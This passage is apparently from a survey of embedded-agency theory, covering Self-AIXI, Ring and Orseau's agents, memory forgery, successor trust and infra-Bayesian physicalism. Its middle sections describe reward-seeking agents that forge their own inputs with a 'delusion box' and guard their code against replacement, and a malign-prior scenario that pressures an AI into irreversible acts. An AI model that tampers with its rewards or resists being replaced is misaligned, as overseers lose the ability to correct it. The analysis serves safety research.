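Wyeth suggested that Self-AIXI could fail to converge for this reason, and Meulemans and colleagues proved it. In the simplest case of their construction, the agent chooses "up" or "down" at every step. Up gives a fixed reward, say 0.85, but only as long as the agent has never chosen down. Down gives a reward of 1 if the previous action was also down, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=0.9$, choosing up forever has a value of 0.85, while choosing down forever has a value of 0.9 because only the first step gives no reward.

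Suppose the agent knows these rules but expects to choose up at every later step. It then expects a single down to earn nothing, now or later, so it chooses up at every step, as its self-model predicts. If it had chosen down once, a second down would have been worth 0.1 and up would have been worth nothing, so it would have kept choosing down. The self-model wrongly predicts up in that case, but its predictions all come true because the agent never chooses the first down.

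For any fixed number of planning steps $k$, Meulemans and colleagues delay the reward for going down so that a $k$-step planner makes this mistake. They then choose a universal computer on which short programs encode both the rules of the game and the policy of going up. The agent starts with nearly correct beliefs about the environment, and the true universe is among its hypotheses, yet it never reaches the best policy. The result also covers Self-AIXI and disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture, because a simplicity-weighted mixture over all programs is not an exotic class. But the result depends on a universal computer chosen to produce the failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure would be with an ordinary one.

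Meulemans and colleagues also prove that convergence does not need the extra condition if the agent keeps lengthening its planning horizon. In the game above, an agent that chose 29 actions itself would see that going down yields more reward, even if it expected to go up afterward. Rewards beyond a distant horizon count for so little that mistakes in the self-model stop mattering. But this brings back much of the search that self-prediction was meant to replace.

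### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth tried to replace the "sensible off-policy" condition with a more transparent one, for a one-step planner whose joint mixture $\rho$ uses a reflective oracle. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, which involves no chance, and let $\pi_S$ be the agent's own policy. Wyeth's theorem was that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that the agent's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible if

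$$\rho(h)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S}(h)\quad\text{for every history }h$$

Wyeth expected an agent that is almost certain of its environment and its own policy to behave almost optimally. If the agent had no doubt at all and its predictions were right after every possible action, the later actions it predicted would be the ones it would choose. Each would be the best choice given the ones after it, so taking a single "max" at each step would produce a full plan.

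Wyeth later added a note saying the proof is broken. At one point, the proof assumes that the agent's forecasts are based on the best action at each later step, but the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth thinks a special choice of reflective oracle might repair the result, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

A mixture of two universes shows how self-trust can fail to help an agent plan. The agent gives weight 0.99 to a universe in which it stays on the island but would swim if it ever found itself in the water. In the other universe, it jumps and then sinks nine times out of ten. Considering a jump rules out the first universe, so the agent values jumping at 0.1 and stays. The first universe correctly describes the agent's policy, including that it would swim, but the agent can't use that description to evaluate a jump, even if that universe has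 weight 0.999.

The answer depends on whether the agent treats an action it is considering as evidence about its own policy. Wyeth notes that the Self-AIXI paper is inconsistent about this, though the action seems meant to count as evidence. If the agent kept its 99% confidence while it considered the jump, it would expect to swim, value jumping at about 0.99, and jump.

### Trust and corruption

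An agent that plans its whole future would get into the water, because it treats swimming as its own choice. It would also keep going back into the radioactive room, because it treats its movements there as its own choice too. A one-step planner can learn from its record that its movements go wrong in the room, and it then stays in the corridor.

In both examples, the agent predicts that it will act badly after its next step. In the radioactive room the prediction is right, because the hardware will override the agent's choice. On the island it is wrong, because the agent would be free to swim. An agent certain that it will carry out its plans can't learn that the hardware will override it, because it gives that hypothesis zero weight and no amount of evidence can raise it. If the agent is instead unsure whether it will carry out its plans, it may never find out that it is free to swim.

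A possible compromise is strong but not complete trust. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its hardware is sound, and that sound hardware gets one movement in a hundred wrong. If radiation corrupts four movements in five, two wrong movements in a row shift the odds to about 65 to 1 in favour of corruption. An agent that trusts too much will correct itself in this way if it can survive its mistakes, but one that trusts too little may never do so, because its distrust keeps it from trying.

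Corruption can even help an agent learn. Wyeth argues that a one-step planner's estimates converge to the true values if the hardware gives every action some fixed chance of happening at every step, and if the oracle's class contains the environment, the policy and the corruption rule. For example, an agent that avoids water would eventually enter it because of a fault and learn that it can swim.

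### The comparison with trained sequence models

Many AI systems start from a model trained to predict the next item in a sequence of observations and actions. Meulemans and colleagues regard such a model as a practical counterpart of the joint mixture. They compare the $k$-step planner to MuZero and the one-step planner to simpler methods that learn the value of each action and pick the action with the highest value. Catt and colleagues see a similar use for Self-AIXI, which relies less on planning and more on prediction, a task large language models do well.

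Meulemans and colleagues support the comparison with argument rather than experiments, and they note that the two kinds of system learn very differently. Their ideal agent updates exact probabilities over one unbroken life. Developers train real models by making many small adjustments to a network's parameters on batches of separate episodes, and the model then adapts further to its current context. Some theoretical work suggests that this training can approximate Bayesian inference, but it is an open problem whether it can do so reliably from a starting point that favours simple explanations.

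After the initial training, developers usually treat the predictive model as a starting policy and improve it by reinforcement learning on past results. A one-step planner, by contrast, would keep using the model to predict the future, including how its own behaviour will change. A system that chooses actions this way could have the swimmer's problem. If its training data showed it abandoning long tasks halfway, it might decline to start one that it would in fact finish.

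The convergence theorems do not cover systems that improve their choices by writing out their reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues note that such reasoning adds computation but no new observations, so it can help an imperfect predictor but would be redundant for an ideal one. Catt and colleagues warn that Self-AIXI's guarantees no longer hold if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian mixtures. They see a safety advantage in keeping Self-AIXI's self-model separate from its beliefs about the environment, because people can then inspect the self-model on its own. A single network that predicts both actions and percepts lacks this separation, as does the joint mixture it resembles.

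## What if the world computes the agent and can change it?

A joint model generates the agent's actions along with its percepts, but it still reserves a place in the history for each action. In the physical world, an agent's program and memory are arrangements of matter that other events can rewrite. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), the basic condition of embodiment is that the agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state. The paper also describes partial forms of embodiment, such as a simulated agent that must find a resource to keep its eyesight.

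Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the agent's protection in stages. They let the world overwrite the agent's code, then its memory, and finally had the world run the agent.

### Forged observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents that plan as AIXI does but value different things. The first maximizes reward. The second has a goal that its observations can satisfy only once, and it prefers to reach that goal sooner. The third, a prediction-seeker, scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The fourth, a knowledge-seeker, tries to rule out hypotheses with as much total weight as possible.

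Each agent can use a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's inputs and runs any program the agent sends it. The box represents any shortcut an agent could use to tamper with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

The reward-seeker programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it assigns probability $p$ to the box being there and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ if the box is there but it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box if $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 2/3 when $\bar r$ is 1/2, and may use it at a lower $p$.

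The goal-seeker values reaching its goal half as much with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and forging the right observations takes three, the goal-seeker prefers the box once $p$ exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeker gives itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau suggested that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake. But he added that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it can mistake noise for information and watch television static forever. He said a later version avoids this flaw.

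### When the world can overwrite the code

Ring and Orseau then moved the agent's program into the environment. At each step, the program outputs instructions for the box, an ordinary action, and a proposed version of its own code. The environment determines which code the agent gets, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. Death here means that another program replaces the agent's, rather than a shortfall in probability. The replacement could be a "simpleton" that repeats one fixed action forever.

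For comparison, Ring and Orseau added a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step as long as its code is unchanged. The reward-seeker eventually behaves exactly like this agent. Once the box shows a reward of 1 at every step, the reward-seeker cannot increase its total, and only losing its code can reduce it. The reward-seeker can leave its other observations unaltered and keep watching for threats.

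The prediction-seeker also needs to survive, but it has to replace everything it sees with something predictable, and watching for danger causes prediction errors. The goal-seeker may first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since a simpleton can't explore intelligently. But survival alone has no value for it, so it keeps investigating the world, more cautiously.

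Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and only some of them have proofs. The equivalence between the reward-seeker and the survival agent assumes that the agent knows its environment and that the simpleton is the only possible replacement. If an action once caused the world to delete the agent's code for a step, a survival agent that has to learn its environment may never try that action again, even after the action has become harmless.

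An agent might also choose to change its own code. Hibbard (2015) proves in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an optimal agent outside its environment and with enough computing power never does so if it changes its code only for a strict improvement. A better successor would have to make a better choice at some later step, but the original program would already make the best choice there. Since the agent judges every successor by its current goals, it has no reason to change those goals either.

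The proof assumes that the environment can access the agent only through actions and observations. An environment that can also read the agent's code can reward the agent for changing it. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which the agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to choose any further actions. An agent that maximizes reward accepts, and if it was wrong about the offer, it is left with very little.

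### Counterfeit memories

In Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), the world cannot change the agent's code but can rewrite its record of actions and percepts. A deterministic agent can check this record by working out what it would have done after each recorded percept. If a recorded action differs, the record is false.

A world that edits the record carefully can pass this check. It could let the record grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken, so the agent notices nothing. With a reliable clock, the agent could tell that the record is too short. Orseau and Ring argue that even with a clock, the world can keep replacing one complete false past with another if the agent's behaviour has become predictable. This happens to the reward-seeker and the prediction-seeker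 in some environments. Orseau and Ring think the knowledge-seeker is too unpredictable to be fooled more than finitely often, but acknowledge a gap in this argument.

They also prove that some worlds of this kind reward only random behaviour. Suppose the agent has two actions. After each of the first two steps, the world gives no reward and writes a fixed memory. From the third step on, it compares the agent's current action with the agent's second action. If they match, the world again gives no reward and writes the same memory. If they differ, it gives a reward of 1. A deterministic agent always finds the same memory, so it repeats its action and never earns a reward. An agent that ignores its memory and flips a coin earns 1/2 per step on average. In AIXI's framework, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

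This result depends on the world controlling all of the agent's memory. A single protected bit that alternated between 0 and 1 would let a deterministic agent alternate its actions and do as well as the coin-flipper. Hibbard similarly suggests a small secure memory that holds cryptographic keys for checking the rest of the agent's memory.

Randomness also protects an agent from rivals that can predict it. Hibbard simulated games of matching pennies in which each player predicted the other with a lookup table that grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. More frequent random moves made the contest stable.

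An agent that knows its memory may be false has to ask how likely each possible world was to produce it. It doesn't even know how many steps have passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose the probability

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

for a memory $m$. Here $w_q$ is the weight of program $q$, $q_t$ is the memory it writes at step $t$, $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to that step, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the step weights. A program that always writes $m$ contributes its whole weight, while one that writes $m$ only at step $t$ contributes the fraction $\gamma_t/\Gamma$ of its weight.

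When the agent also acts, the calculation becomes circular. Its best action depends on what it will do with its next memory, and that depends on what it probably did to get there. Orseau and Ring avoid this by averaging over all possible sequences of past actions, but they suspect there is no perfect way to assign probabilities to those sequences.

### History as a sequence of agents

All these agents still run on a computer outside the world. Orseau and Ring remove that computer in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They start from two earlier definitions of intelligence. The first, under which AIXI scores highest, ignores how much computation an agent needs. Under the second, Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality" (1995), an agent is optimal if its program is the best that its particular machine can run in the time available, but that machine is still separate from the environment.

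Orseau and Ring first let the agent's program propose its successor while the world decides what the successor will be. The world can write observations directly into the successor, so the model no longer needs separate channels for actions and percepts. They then let the world do the computing as well, which merges the proposal and the world's response into a single step. The history becomes a sequence $\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3,\dots$, in which $\pi_t$ is the agent's entire code and memory at step $t$. Its value is

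$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to step $t$. The world produces each next agent with probability $\rho$, the utility $u$ scores the sequence so far between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of that step. The best initial program is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\ell}}V(\pi_1)$$

where $\Pi^{\ell}$ contains the programs of at most $\ell$ bits. The formula maximizes only once, before the history begins, and everything after that follows from $\rho$.

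The length limit $\ell$ applies only to the initial program, and afterwards the agent can grow as far as the world allows. Without the limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $\ell$ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write.

One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their eight neighbours. The agent begins as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a pattern called its "heart" stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose an unprotected heart survives each step with probability 0.9, and a shield raises this to 0.99. If step $t$ has weight $0.1\times0.9^{t-1}$, the unprotected design has a value of about 0.43 and the shielded one about 0.82, so the shielded design is better if it fits into $\ell$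 bits.

The formula needs no separate limit on computing time because the world already imposes one. If a program needs 100 steps to work out how to dodge a glider that arrives after 30, its answer comes too late to count. The formula also accounts for the side effects of computing, so it can represent Soares's Heating Up game, in which the heat an agent generates can destroy its prize.

### Who makes the choice?

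According to Orseau and Ring, only whoever writes the initial program exercises "genuine choice". The distribution $\rho$ represents what these designers believe about the world, and Orseau and Ring recommend a universal mixture biased by everything the designers know. The utility $u$ is also the designers' standard, and the program need not represent it. The program doesn't have to reason about itself either, because the formula selects whichever program does best, whether or not it does so.

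Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the programmers are part of the world too, but their formula evaluates programs from outside it. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, from Demski and Garrabrant's series, objects that AIXI defines rationality only through an agent much bigger than its environment. Orseau and Ring's best program can be small, but finding it exactly would require averaging over every possible future of the world, which real programmers can only approximate.

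Nothing keeps the agent separate from its surroundings after the first step, either. Its core may move away from the original cells, and $\pi_t$ may only give the utility function a view of part of the world. Orseau and Ring allow $\pi_t$ to cover the entire environment. They leave open what makes something the same agent over time and what it means for it to die. In the interview, Orseau responded to the complaint that this is too general. He said that a stone also fits the framework, but he blamed the real world for any difficulty in using it, since a real AI might copy itself and spread over many machines, leaving no single agent to point to.

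Hibbard calls the framework elegant but doubts that it can be the basis of a solution, because it doesn't specify how to calculate $\rho$. Orseau and Ring say that they "greatly lack insight" into it. Their suggestion of a universal mixture partly answers Hibbard's objection, but it describes what the designers believe before the agent starts and doesn't explain how an agent inside the world should form beliefs. Hibbard instead proposes an agent that learns a model of itself from its history and uses that model to judge whether more computing power would help.

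Wyeth and Hutter grant that Orseau and Ring's framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. AIXI's guarantees rely on a fixed division between actions and percepts, and Orseau and Ring prove no comparable result about what their best program would learn.

### Can an agent approve its successor?

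A self-improving agent might use a similar formula to choose its next version. It then has to predict the behaviour of a program at least as capable as itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that departs from a safe default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good.

Suppose the agent considers a successor with the same safeguard and the same logic. The agent might argue that the successor can do no harm, because it will either take the default action or have a proof that another action is at least as good. This argument assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, which also causes the five-and-ten problem, a logic that assumes this about its own proofs can prove false statements, including that the default is the worst possible action. Without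 the assumption, the agent cannot justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

Too much trust can also make an agent put off a task forever. Suppose it wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that the button will get pressed later, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

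Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. The agent can use a series of logics, trusting only those weaker than its current one, but an agent that starts at level seven can justify rewriting itself only seven times. Another series permits unlimited rewrites but covers only claims that a program can check up to any given time, such as that the AI has not destroyed the world by then. Orseau and Ring's evaluator avoids the problem because it assesses programs from outside and never has to trust its own successor.

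### An automaton in a bigger world

*The World Is Bigger!*, by Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, also has the world run the agent, but makes the stronger assumptions that the world can carry out any computation and that the same local rule applies everywhere. The Game of Life meets both conditions. A cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours, and its state two steps later depends on itself and the 24 cells around it.

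An agent is an automaton in a finite region of this world, with input cells, output cells and an internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory interacting with a partially observed environment if, over some fixed number of steps, the input cells include everything outside the internal state that can affect that state. The usual boundary between agent and environment thus follows from the world's rules, but it doesn't protect the agent. A glider that hits the region arrives as an input and may wreck the internal state.

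The agent is a finite automaton, so its number of internal states limits its capacity. For example, an internal state of ten Life cells has 1,024 possible configurations, so with a constant input the agent must start repeating within 1,024 updates. A larger agent has more configurations, but always fewer than the world can have. The agent may also need several of the world's steps to complete one of its own, and it cannot be arbitrarily small, so it can't observe the world in full detail.

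Lewandowski and colleagues propose to measure how well such an agent adapts by its "interactivity":

$$I=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's inputs and outputs over a fixed number of future steps, with or without access to past inputs and outputs. An agent that always outputs 0 in an unchanging world scores close to zero because its future is simple. Random behaviour also scores close to zero because the past doesn't help predict it. The highest achievable score grows with the agent's capacity.

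They propose, as a speculative thesis, that this quantity measures the ability to keep adapting. The exact definition seems too broad for that, because an automaton that stores 1,000 random bits and replays them in a loop scores about 1,000 bits, although it learns nothing new.

Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so their practical version takes the prediction errors of a predictor that has stopped learning and subtracts those of one that continues to learn. An agent whose predictor stops learning therefore scores zero.

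In the experiments, the agent saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor forecast its future actions, while a neural network chose them and was trained to maximize the score over ten simulated steps. Networks with only linear layers kept their scores up by producing slowly changing waves. Greater depth helped a lot, and greater width a little. Networks with the non-linear function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern.

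The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten simulated steps made them behave like networks of 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability may explain part of the difference. The experiments had no outside environment that could compute or damage the agent, so they test continual learning and provide little evidence about embedding.

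## How does an agent find itself in a world described from outside?

AIXI and joint models assign probabilities to the history of one agent. A theory in physics instead describes fields and particles, and its equations have no term for a camera or a choice of action. To test such a theory or act on it, an agent needs a bridge rule, a further hypothesis that links the description of the world to what the agent perceives and does. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Daniel Filan, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said that quantum field theory is not about what her eyes will see when she moves her head two degrees to the right.

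AIXI's hypotheses are programs that can contain bridge rules, but AIXI doesn't separate these rules from the rest of the program. A program that predicts a camera's signal might first compute a galaxy, then apply a bridge rule that finds the camera in that galaxy and converts the light on its sensor into pixels. The program also needs a bridge rule in the other direction, from the agent's output to the voltage on a motor.

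### The cost of an address

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, proposed counting the two parts separately for an observer who doesn't act. One program, $q$, generates a universe. Another, $s$, reads that universe and extracts what one observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest

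$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s)$$

Without the second term, the winning theory could be useless. A very short program can print the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. The resulting sequence contains every finite binary string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But an observer can't use the sequence to predict anything without knowing where to look, and specifying that position takes about as many bits as writing out the record.

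Suppose an observer has seen 1,000 bits, and a program that prints all binary numbers takes 50 bits. Pointing to the observer's record in the output takes about 1,000 more, for a total of 1,050. A second theory takes 600 bits to state its laws and 20 bits to locate the observer among about a million places in its world, for a total of 620. The second theory also predicts bit 1,001 without any additional bits, whereas in the list of all numbers, pointing to a record that continues with 0 takes as many bits as pointing to one that continues with 1.

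Hutter estimated how many bits it takes to specify one person's location in the actual universe. It takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun among roughly $3\times10^{22}$ stars, 3 to pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 to pick out one of 7 billion people, for a total of 111. He guessed that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might need only a tenth of that. The location adds less than 1% even to the shorter program. Hutter concluded that a theory can put us at an unremarkable place in a huge universe if it predicts enough to make up for the added length.

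These 111 bits leave out the bridge rule's instructions for recognizing a star or a person in a list of physical quantities, and for turning the state of an eye into a signal. Hutter's program $s$ has to do this too, but he left perception out of this estimate. Christiano guessed a much higher figure, 10,000 bits, for the signals on a computer's two wires.

Even a 10,000-bit bridge rule would do little harm to Solomonoff's predictor. In a deterministic world, each extra bit of program length allows at most one more wrong guess, and a camera can send 10,000 bits in a fraction of a second. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed the theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, reply that practical learners may make far more wrong guesses per bit. An agent that has to find a 20-bit password by trial and error may need a million attempts. They also think the bridge rule is probably longer than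 the laws of physics. If so, the complete hypothesis isn't simple, although the simplicity of nature was the reason for preferring short hypotheses.

### The case for naturalized induction

Naturalized induction is MIRI's name for the problem of learning about the world without assuming a boundary between the learner and the world. Bensinger argues that this problem needs solving because AIXI can't draw conclusions about itself from what happens to others. Bensinger wants a reasoner that treats its own computation as one more physical process, so that it could learn what an anvil might do to its own hardware by watching one crush another machine.

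Kosoy also criticizes AIXI's measure of simplicity, which favors hypotheses that are easy to describe in terms of the agent's input. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel turns black. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. "All pixels black" is easy to describe in terms of the camera's signal. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, this hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one, and nothing the agent sees before the towel lands can lower that ratio. Writing the same exception into the laws of physics would require a description of the camera, which might take thousands of bits.

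Bensinger feared that AIXI would give too little weight to a real interruption, the anvil. Kosoy has the opposite concern, that it gives too much weight to an absurd one. Both problems arise because AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by how simply it predicts the agent's observations, rather than by how simply it describes the world from outside.

Kosoy also points out that such an agent has no use for theories of its own origin. Evolution explains why biologists exist, and a biologist can count that as evidence for evolution. AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it does not need a theory to explain why it exists.

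Kosoy's most unusual argument builds on Christiano's claim that Solomonoff's prior is "malign". Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws might want to influence ours. They could simulate what a powerful AI in our world would see, and write the results somewhere that is easy to describe in their own physics. If this makes the bridge rule 100 bits shorter than in the true hypothesis, and the rest of the hypothesis is no longer than its counterpart, the AI considers it at least $2^{100}$ times as likely that it lives in their simulation as in our world. The beings could then change the simulation at a chosen moment, so that the AI expects a disaster unless it does something irreversible for them. Kosoy grants that this sounds absurd but finds it more convincing the longer she thinks about it. The argument works only if such beings exist, care about our world and can predict it well.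 It also requires their entire hypothesis to be shorter than the true one, and nobody has calculated whether it would be.

### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to remove the bridge rule from the hypotheses. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, an earlier theory by Kosoy and Appel that replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set and picks the policy for which that result is best, without ranking the distributions by how likely they are.

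For example, suppose an agent knows only that the probability of a bit being 1 is between 0.3 and 0.6. A ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 1 is worth 0.3 to the agent, and a ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 0 is worth 0.4. The two values add to less than one because the worst case is a probability of 0.3 for the first ticket and 0.6 for the second. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty.

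Sets are useful when the agent can't describe the whole truth. Kosoy's example is a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a rule while the odd-numbered bits fit none of the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent may then fail to learn the rule for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the set of all possibilities in which the even bits follow the rule as a single hypothesis, and the truth only needs to lie somewhere in that set. An agent inside the world always faces this problem, since it is too small to contain a full description of that world. Reflective oracles solve it by enlarging the class of hypotheses until it includes the agent, whereas infra-Bayesianism lets the hypotheses be incomplete.

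### Facts about programs and facts about physics

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism is a set of distributions over pairs $(y,x)$. The first member, $y$, which Kosoy calls a computational universe, assigns an output to every program the agent considers. In one computational universe the program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 63, and in another it returns 42. The agent needs both because it does not know in advance what its programs will return. Programs that never halt also get an output, which is harmless because no evidence could contradict it. The second member, $x$, is a possible state or history of the physical universe, which each hypothesis may describe in its own terms, such as atoms or quantum fields.

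The important part of the hypothesis is the connection between $x$ and $y$. Neither $x$ nor its laws have to mention the agent's percepts or actions. For example, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, the number on the screen depends on the program's output, so the hypothesis links certain values of $y$ to certain values of $x$.

Kosoy and Appel then define the bridge transform, an operation that uses these links to determine which programs the physical world runs. Roughly, it compares how the world would look if a program returned 0 with how it would look if the program returned 1. If the two worlds look the same, nothing physical depends on the output, and the world need not be running the program. If they have nothing in common, the world is certainly running it.

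### A program with one bit of output

Suppose there is a single program, which returns 0 or 1, and the physical universe consists of a lamp. The agent does not know what the program returns, but its hypothesis specifies how the lamp behaves in each case.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the program returns 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| If the program returns 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Common to both cases | 0.2 | 0.1 |

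The bottom row contains the smaller number in each column. These numbers add up to 0.3, the part of the lamp's behaviour that could be the same whatever the program returns. In the remaining 0.7, the lamp is off if the program returns 0 and on if it returns 1. The bridge transform therefore allows a probability of at most 0.3 that the world does not run the program. This limit would be 1 if the lamp's behaviour did not depend on the program, and 0 if the lamp always displayed the output correctly.

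The formal definition adds a third member, $\alpha$, to each pair $(y,x)$. It is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open, and it must contain $y$. If $\alpha$ contains only one output for a program, the world runs that program. The new distributions also have to pass a test. Take any rule that changes the outputs, apply it to $y$, and throw away the cases where the new $y$ is no longer in $\alpha$. After ignoring $\alpha$, what remains must still belong to the original hypothesis. In other words, if the world doesn't run a program, changing the program's output must not take the agent outside what it already considered possible. (The sets may contain distributions that add up to less than one, which is why throwing cases away is allowed.)

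This test shows why a single distribution is not enough. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of 1/2. Let $u$ be the probability that the world does not run the program, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities that it runs the program and gets 0 or 1. Changing every output to 0 leaves a total of $p_0+u$, which cannot exceed the 1/2 that the agent gave to 0. Similarly, changing every output to 1 shows that $p_1+u$ is at most 1/2. Adding these gives $p_0+p_1+2u\le1$. But $p_0+p_1+u=1$, so $u$ must be zero, which means the world runs the program even if the lamp does not depend on it at all.

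Kosoy writes that a Bayesian hypothesis implies that "more or less, all programs are always running". An agent can ask whether anything in the world determines a program's output only if it leaves that output open.

### Looking for one's own source code

The agent finds itself by applying the bridge transform to its own program. It knows its source code, since a program can always obtain a copy of itself. This code turns a history of actions and percepts into the next action. If the world runs the code on a certain history, the agent exists in that world and has had that history.

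In Kosoy's example, an agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. It considers its own program with the red room as input, and supposes that the program's output determines whether it lifts its left or its right hand. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see the red room. With the lamp's numbers, the agent would be in the red room with probability at least 0.7.

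To evaluate a policy, the agent similarly keeps only the part of its beliefs in which its program follows that policy, then calculates the worst expected loss. The choice of policy makes no difference in a world that never runs the agent's code, so the agent can ignore that world. A theory that explains how the agent came to exist therefore has more influence on its decisions than one that makes its existence unlikely.

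A program can also run on false memories, for example if someone simulates the agent waking up with a past it never had. An agent that took such cases into account could never trust its memory, so it could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for an action only if the world also ran its code at every earlier step of the history. This condition keeps learning possible but does not help an agent detect the kind of forgery Orseau and Ring studied.

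In this theory, the world either runs the agent's program in a given history or doesn't, and the number of copies does not matter. Kosoy asks whether two servers in one room count as two copies of an AI, and whether a single computer counts as two if it calculates every byte twice to catch errors. She sees no principled place to draw the line.

The agent's values also concern computations. A physicalist agent that wants paperclips wants the world to run computations that amount to a universe with many paperclips. It doesn't care whether these computations run as ordinary physics or as a simulation. Kosoy admits that some will find this objectionable, but says it removes the puzzle of what makes a simulated thing less real. She has also proposed using the same search for a running program to identify the human an AI should serve.

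Locating the agent still adds some complexity to each hypothesis, which has to link physical states to the outputs of programs. Kosoy expects the agent to learn these links from a prior that favours simple ones. The agent also starts with its source code, which may be very long. But it has this code before it considers any hypothesis, so the code's length counts equally against all of them and does not favour a universe with a convenient place for simulated cameras.

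Kosoy and Appel note that a selfish physicalist is equivalent to a dualistic agent with a peculiar prior. Specifying that prior requires the agent's source code, so a dualistic agent with a million bits of code might give it an initial weight of around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. AIXI has no finite source code. An intelligent physicalist gives very little weight to dualism for the same reason. Wyeth showed that the universal joint and independent mixtures differ only by a constant factor when both use a reflective oracle, but between physicalism and dualism the factor can be too large for the agent to overcome in practice.

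### More computation is never worse

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, which Kosoy calls the theory's "weirdest and most controversial" feature. In the lamp example, 0.3 is only an upper limit on the probability that the program isn't running, and the true value could be as low as zero. A more detailed description of the world could always show that something below the level of the lamp was running the program.

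The agent prepares for the worst case, so it can't act on a wish that a program not run. Suppose the program simulates a person in pain, and the agent loses 1 if the world runs it and 0 otherwise. The program always runs in the worst case, so the expected loss is 1. The loss would still be 1 in a world where the lamp didn't depend on the program, so the agent has no reason to prefer that world, although it contains no sign of the suffering. If the agent instead wanted the program to run, its expected loss would be 0.3 in the world where the lamp depends on the program and 1 in the other, so it would prefer the first.

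The monotonicity principle requires that running more programs never make things worse for the agent. It implies that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, that adding a separate world full of misery can never be bad, and that for a selfish agent nothing is worse than death. Most people, however, can imagine lives and worlds that would be worse than nothing. In the original version, if several copies of the agent have different experiences, only the best-off copy counts.

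When a reader asked how such a theory could model humans, Kosoy replied, "I don't know." She and Appel suggested several possible answers. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution did not need to make them so. An agent can also never be sure that death is final, and if it gives some probability to an afterlife, it may rank death above the worst possible life. Or perhaps one should accept the principle. They argued that an AI with monotonic values would usually still choose well by human standards, because it would go wrong mainly when every option was terrible or when it created several disconnected worlds, but they said this needs more careful analysis.

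### A transform that can rule programs out

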